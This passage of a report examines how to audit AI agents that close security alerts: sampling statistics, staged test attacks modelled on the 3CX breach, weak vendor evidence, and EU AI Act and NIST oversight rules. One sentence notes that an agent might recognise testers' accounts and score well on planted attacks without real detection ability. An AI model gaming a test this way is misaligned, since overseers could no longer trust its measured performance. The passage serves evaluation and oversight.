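real threats. Even if the agent had wrongly closed all 54, about 89 percent of such samples would contain none of them. So a vendor who reports "1,000 closed alerts reviewed, no missed attacks" has shown almost nothing about missed attacks.

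By the rule of three, an analyst would need to read about 25,000 alerts for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 54 missed attacks. At five minutes each, that would take more than 2,000 hours. She would have to read even more if the agent were better. If it missed only three attacks among 445,450 closed alerts, she would need to read about 281,000 for the same chance.

Random samples are still good at finding common faults. If the agent closes 5 percent of its alerts without having all the records, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 50 examples. In PCQuest's *Agentic AI in cybersecurity*, Aaron Bugal of Sophos recommends reviewing completed investigations, especially in the first 90 to 180 days, to see whether the agent classified alerts correctly. This is a sensible way to find common faults, but at the illustrative rate, only about 13 real threats would occur in 90 days,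 and an agent that catches 95 percent of them would probably miss one or none.

Targeted sampling finds missed attacks more efficiently by drawing from alerts where they are more likely, such as those the agent closed with records missing, those on payment systems, and those from machines that later had a confirmed incident. Suppose 9,000 alerts fit this description and contain 27 of the 54 threats. A random sample of 1,000 from that group would contain 3 threats on average, and the chance of drawing none would fall to about 4 percent.

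Sampling only risky alerts requires somebody to guess where the missed attacks are. If the guess is wrong, finding no missed attacks in the sample is even less informative than finding none in a random sample, and an auditor can't use a result from 9,000 risky alerts to judge the other 441,000. She can keep part of the sample random to catch attacks the guess left out. She should also use a reviewer who hasn't seen the agent's verdict.

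### Planted attacks and the 3CX breach

Waiting for real attacks is slow, so a SOC can stage its own. Testers carry out harmless versions of known techniques on real machines and record exactly what they did, so the SOC knows what the agent should have caught. If the agent catches 57 of 60 staged attacks, its measured catch rate is 95 percent, and the true rate for attacks of that kind is probably between 86 and 99 percent. Checking a thousand random closed alerts would give a much less precise estimate.

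The testers should stage intrusions on the machines, not just insert alerts into the queue. Inserted alerts test only the agent, and a real intrusion may never raise an alert. The testers should also plant harmless activity that looks suspicious, such as a new backup program, to see how often the agent disconnects people by mistake.

Planted attacks can't show how many real attacks the SOC receives, or how the agent would handle a technique the testers didn't think of. The attacks have to differ from one another to count as separate trials. An agent may also recognise the testers' usual accounts or tools, so it could score well without being able to detect an unfamiliar attacker. The vendor shouldn't know the dates or methods in advance.

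Attacks that look trustworthy are the hardest cases to plant. In 2023, attackers put malicious code into an update of 3CX's business phone software. The update carried a valid digital signature, and some users at first mistook their security tools' warnings for false alarms. In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, an article for eSecurity Planet, Vuksan (2026) uses the breach to argue that fast AI verdicts need stronger evidence, and offers four tests to apply before agents close alerts. Vuksan co-founded ReversingLabs, which sells tools for analysing malware and software supply chains and has published a guide, *How to build effective agentic SOCs*. He therefore has a commercial interest in persuading SOCs that they need deeper evidence about files. The breach is still a fair example, because a fast agent that trusted the signature would have closed the alert with a reasonable explanation.

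A SOC can plant its own test attack on the same pattern. Testers sign a harmless program as if it came from a trusted supplier, deliver it through the normal update system and have it contact an unfamiliar server. If the agent closes the alert, its report should show whether it examined what the program did or only who had signed it. The testers can then repeat the attack with the network records missing and see whether the agent reports the gap. Finally, they can give the agent a warning from another company two days later and see whether it reopens the alert, because an agent that never rechecks closed alerts would leave the program running however good its first investigation was.

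### Little evidence from working SOCs

Independent before-and-after evidence from working SOCs is scarce. What exists comes mostly from companies that sell or run the systems.

One of the more concrete accounts is TechTarget's *How DXC Technology uses agentic AI in the SOC*, an interview with Mike Baker, the security chief of the IT services company DXC. He says agents now cover all of its security monitoring tools and the work of its most junior analysts, and that the time to acknowledge alerts has improved by 68 to 70 percent. This is a real deployment, but the figure comes from the man who led it. Acknowledging an alert is also the easiest step to speed up, because software could acknowledge every alert on arrival without investigating any.

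A university thesis by Zane gives more detail about a smaller test, which ran a system on 60 real alerts from a live environment. Fixed rules settled 15 percent of them in a tenth of a second, AI agents investigated the rest, and the average time over all 60 was 233 seconds. For severe alerts or uncertain results, another agent challenged the verdict before the system stored it. Analysts were satisfied with 90 percent of the results, which shows that they found the work useful but doesn't show that it was correct. Sixty alerts would also be far too few to measure missed attacks at the illustrative rate.

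The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) compared analysts who had an AI investigation product, Dropzone AI, with analysts who didn't. The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than a single before-and-after figure, but the study used simulated scenarios. Bono's trial of Microsoft's phishing agent also had a control group, but Microsoft was testing its own product.

According to Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained*, no benchmark yet compares the products that vendors sell. It mentions two that compare AI models, and in one of them the best model found only 3.8 percent of the correct flags on average. Vectra, another vendor, also cites a survey of 250 security staff. In that survey, 57 percent of the teams that use AI in the SOC still review every verdict, and only 30 percent let the AI take even low-risk actions automatically. Many deployments therefore don't yet provide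 evidence of what happens when the agent acts alone.

Help Net Security's *Gartner* (2026) gives a headline forecast that 70 percent of SOCs will pilot AI agents and only 15 percent will see results. The article's author works for Prophet Security, which sells such agents and sponsored the piece. The forecast is a good reason to agree on what counts as a result before a pilot starts, though it isn't evidence about any particular product.

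A large company could produce better evidence by running its own trial. It could assign a randomly chosen half of its office networks to the agent for eight weeks and keep the old process on the rest. Splitting by network works better than splitting by alert, because one attack usually sets off several alerts. Testers would plant the same 60 attacks in each half, and someone who didn't know which process had handled each case would mark the results. This trial would probably be large enough to distinguish a 95 percent catch rate from an 80 percent one, but not from a 90 percent one.

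### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal class with extra duties. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable them to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias.

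The article requires oversight proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and setting, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. A SOC could therefore comply while its agents act under rules written in advance. The rules alone would not be enough, though, because the article requires oversight during use. Somebody has to be able to step in, and the test with ten laptops checks this.

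In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe responsibility for automation bias as divided asymmetrically between the provider and the organisation that deploys the system. A vendor can use its manual to warn SOC analysts about the bias, but only the SOC can find out whether they reject wrong recommendations on a busy night. The purchase contract should specify who runs drills to test this and whether the product allows them.

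The duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as critical infrastructure and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A system already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A SOC whose vendor replaces the underlying model every few months should ask whether the vendor considers that a significant change.

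Most security tools will probably fall outside the Act's high-risk class. Its critical infrastructure rules cover "safety components", and under ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, a component meant solely for cybersecurity should not count as one. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guidance gives an example of an AI system outside the class, one that watches an electricity grid's networks for intruders and alerts security staff. In that example, the AI system operates separately from the systems that control the physical grid. An agent that could disconnect those control systems would be a different case, so its owner should get legal advice before relying on the example.

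A system outside the infrastructure category may still be high-risk as part of a regulated product, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a Commission document in which AI-based cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices were expected to be high-risk. That report appears to predate the 2026 amendment, which narrowed the definition of a safety component. The wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* covers components meant to prevent risks to health, safety or property, and those whose failure would endanger them. A security component in a heart monitor could still plausibly meet the second test.

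A SOC could also bring itself into the high-risk class by how it measures its staff. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance treats as high-risk an AI scheduler that ranks workers on their behaviour and gives the best shifts to the highest-ranked. A SOC that fed analysts' review times and override rates into a similar scheduler would be doing much the same. The guidance also casts doubt on oversight that exists only on paper. In one example, humans at a ride-hailing company formally oversee drivers' pay, but the algorithm sets it in practice and appeals rarely change anything.

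These examples come from the European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, on which it took comments until 23 July 2026. The guidelines are not binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities that enforce the Act to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

### What NIST's framework asks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a voluntary list of results that a security programme should achieve. *INTEL-2* (2026), a blog post by the vendor FIR Risk Platform, claims that NIST built the framework's detection and response parts on the assumption that AI detects and humans validate. It cites three entries and paraphrases one, RS.MA-02, as human triage of alerts before escalation.

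That reading goes too far, because RS.MA-02 calls for the organisation to triage and validate incident reports without specifying that a person must do it. The other two entries, on monitoring networks and analysing potentially harmful events, also leave open whether people or software do the work. A vendor therefore can't cite the entries as proof that full automation breaks NIST's rules, and a SOC's use of the framework doesn't prove that humans make the decisions. An auditor can still use RS.MA-02 to ask who or what validated each report in her sample, and what they checked.
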